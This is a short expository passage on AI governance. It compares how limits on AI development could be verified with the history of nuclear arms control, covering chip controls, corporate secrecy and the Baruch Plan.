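Private development of AI could make verification either easier or harder. A government can require companies to keep records and punish them for lying. No foreign inspector had that power over the Soviet bomb programme. But companies have customers and investors who would lose money under a limit, and they can lobby against one. A government that wanted to cheat could also let a company do the work and then deny responsibility.

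Part of the list Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021 is out of date, because AI now looks more like early nuclear technology in its secrecy. They described AI as more public and widely shared, but Daley, writing in 2026, treats the details of training as proprietary or secret and worries that inspectors would expose them.

Some of the differences weaken comparisons that look promising. Controlling chips resembles controlling uranium, for example, but chips emit no radiation that could help an inspector find them, according to work by Sastry and colleagues that Hatz cites. Hatz argues that the nuclear record is still useful where the technologies differ, because it can help identify proposals that are likely to fail. The Baruch Plan suggests that a rival will distrust an arrangement that preserves the leader's advantage for most of its duration.

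That lesson comes from very little evidence. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the talks of the 1940s as, to some extent, a single case whose outcome one large shock could have changed. They recommend studying how officials made their decisions instead of relying mainly on the result. Later talks add less evidence than it might seem, because the failures of the Baruch Plan, Open Skies and the comprehensive test ban were all part of the same US-Soviet rivalry and so were not independent.
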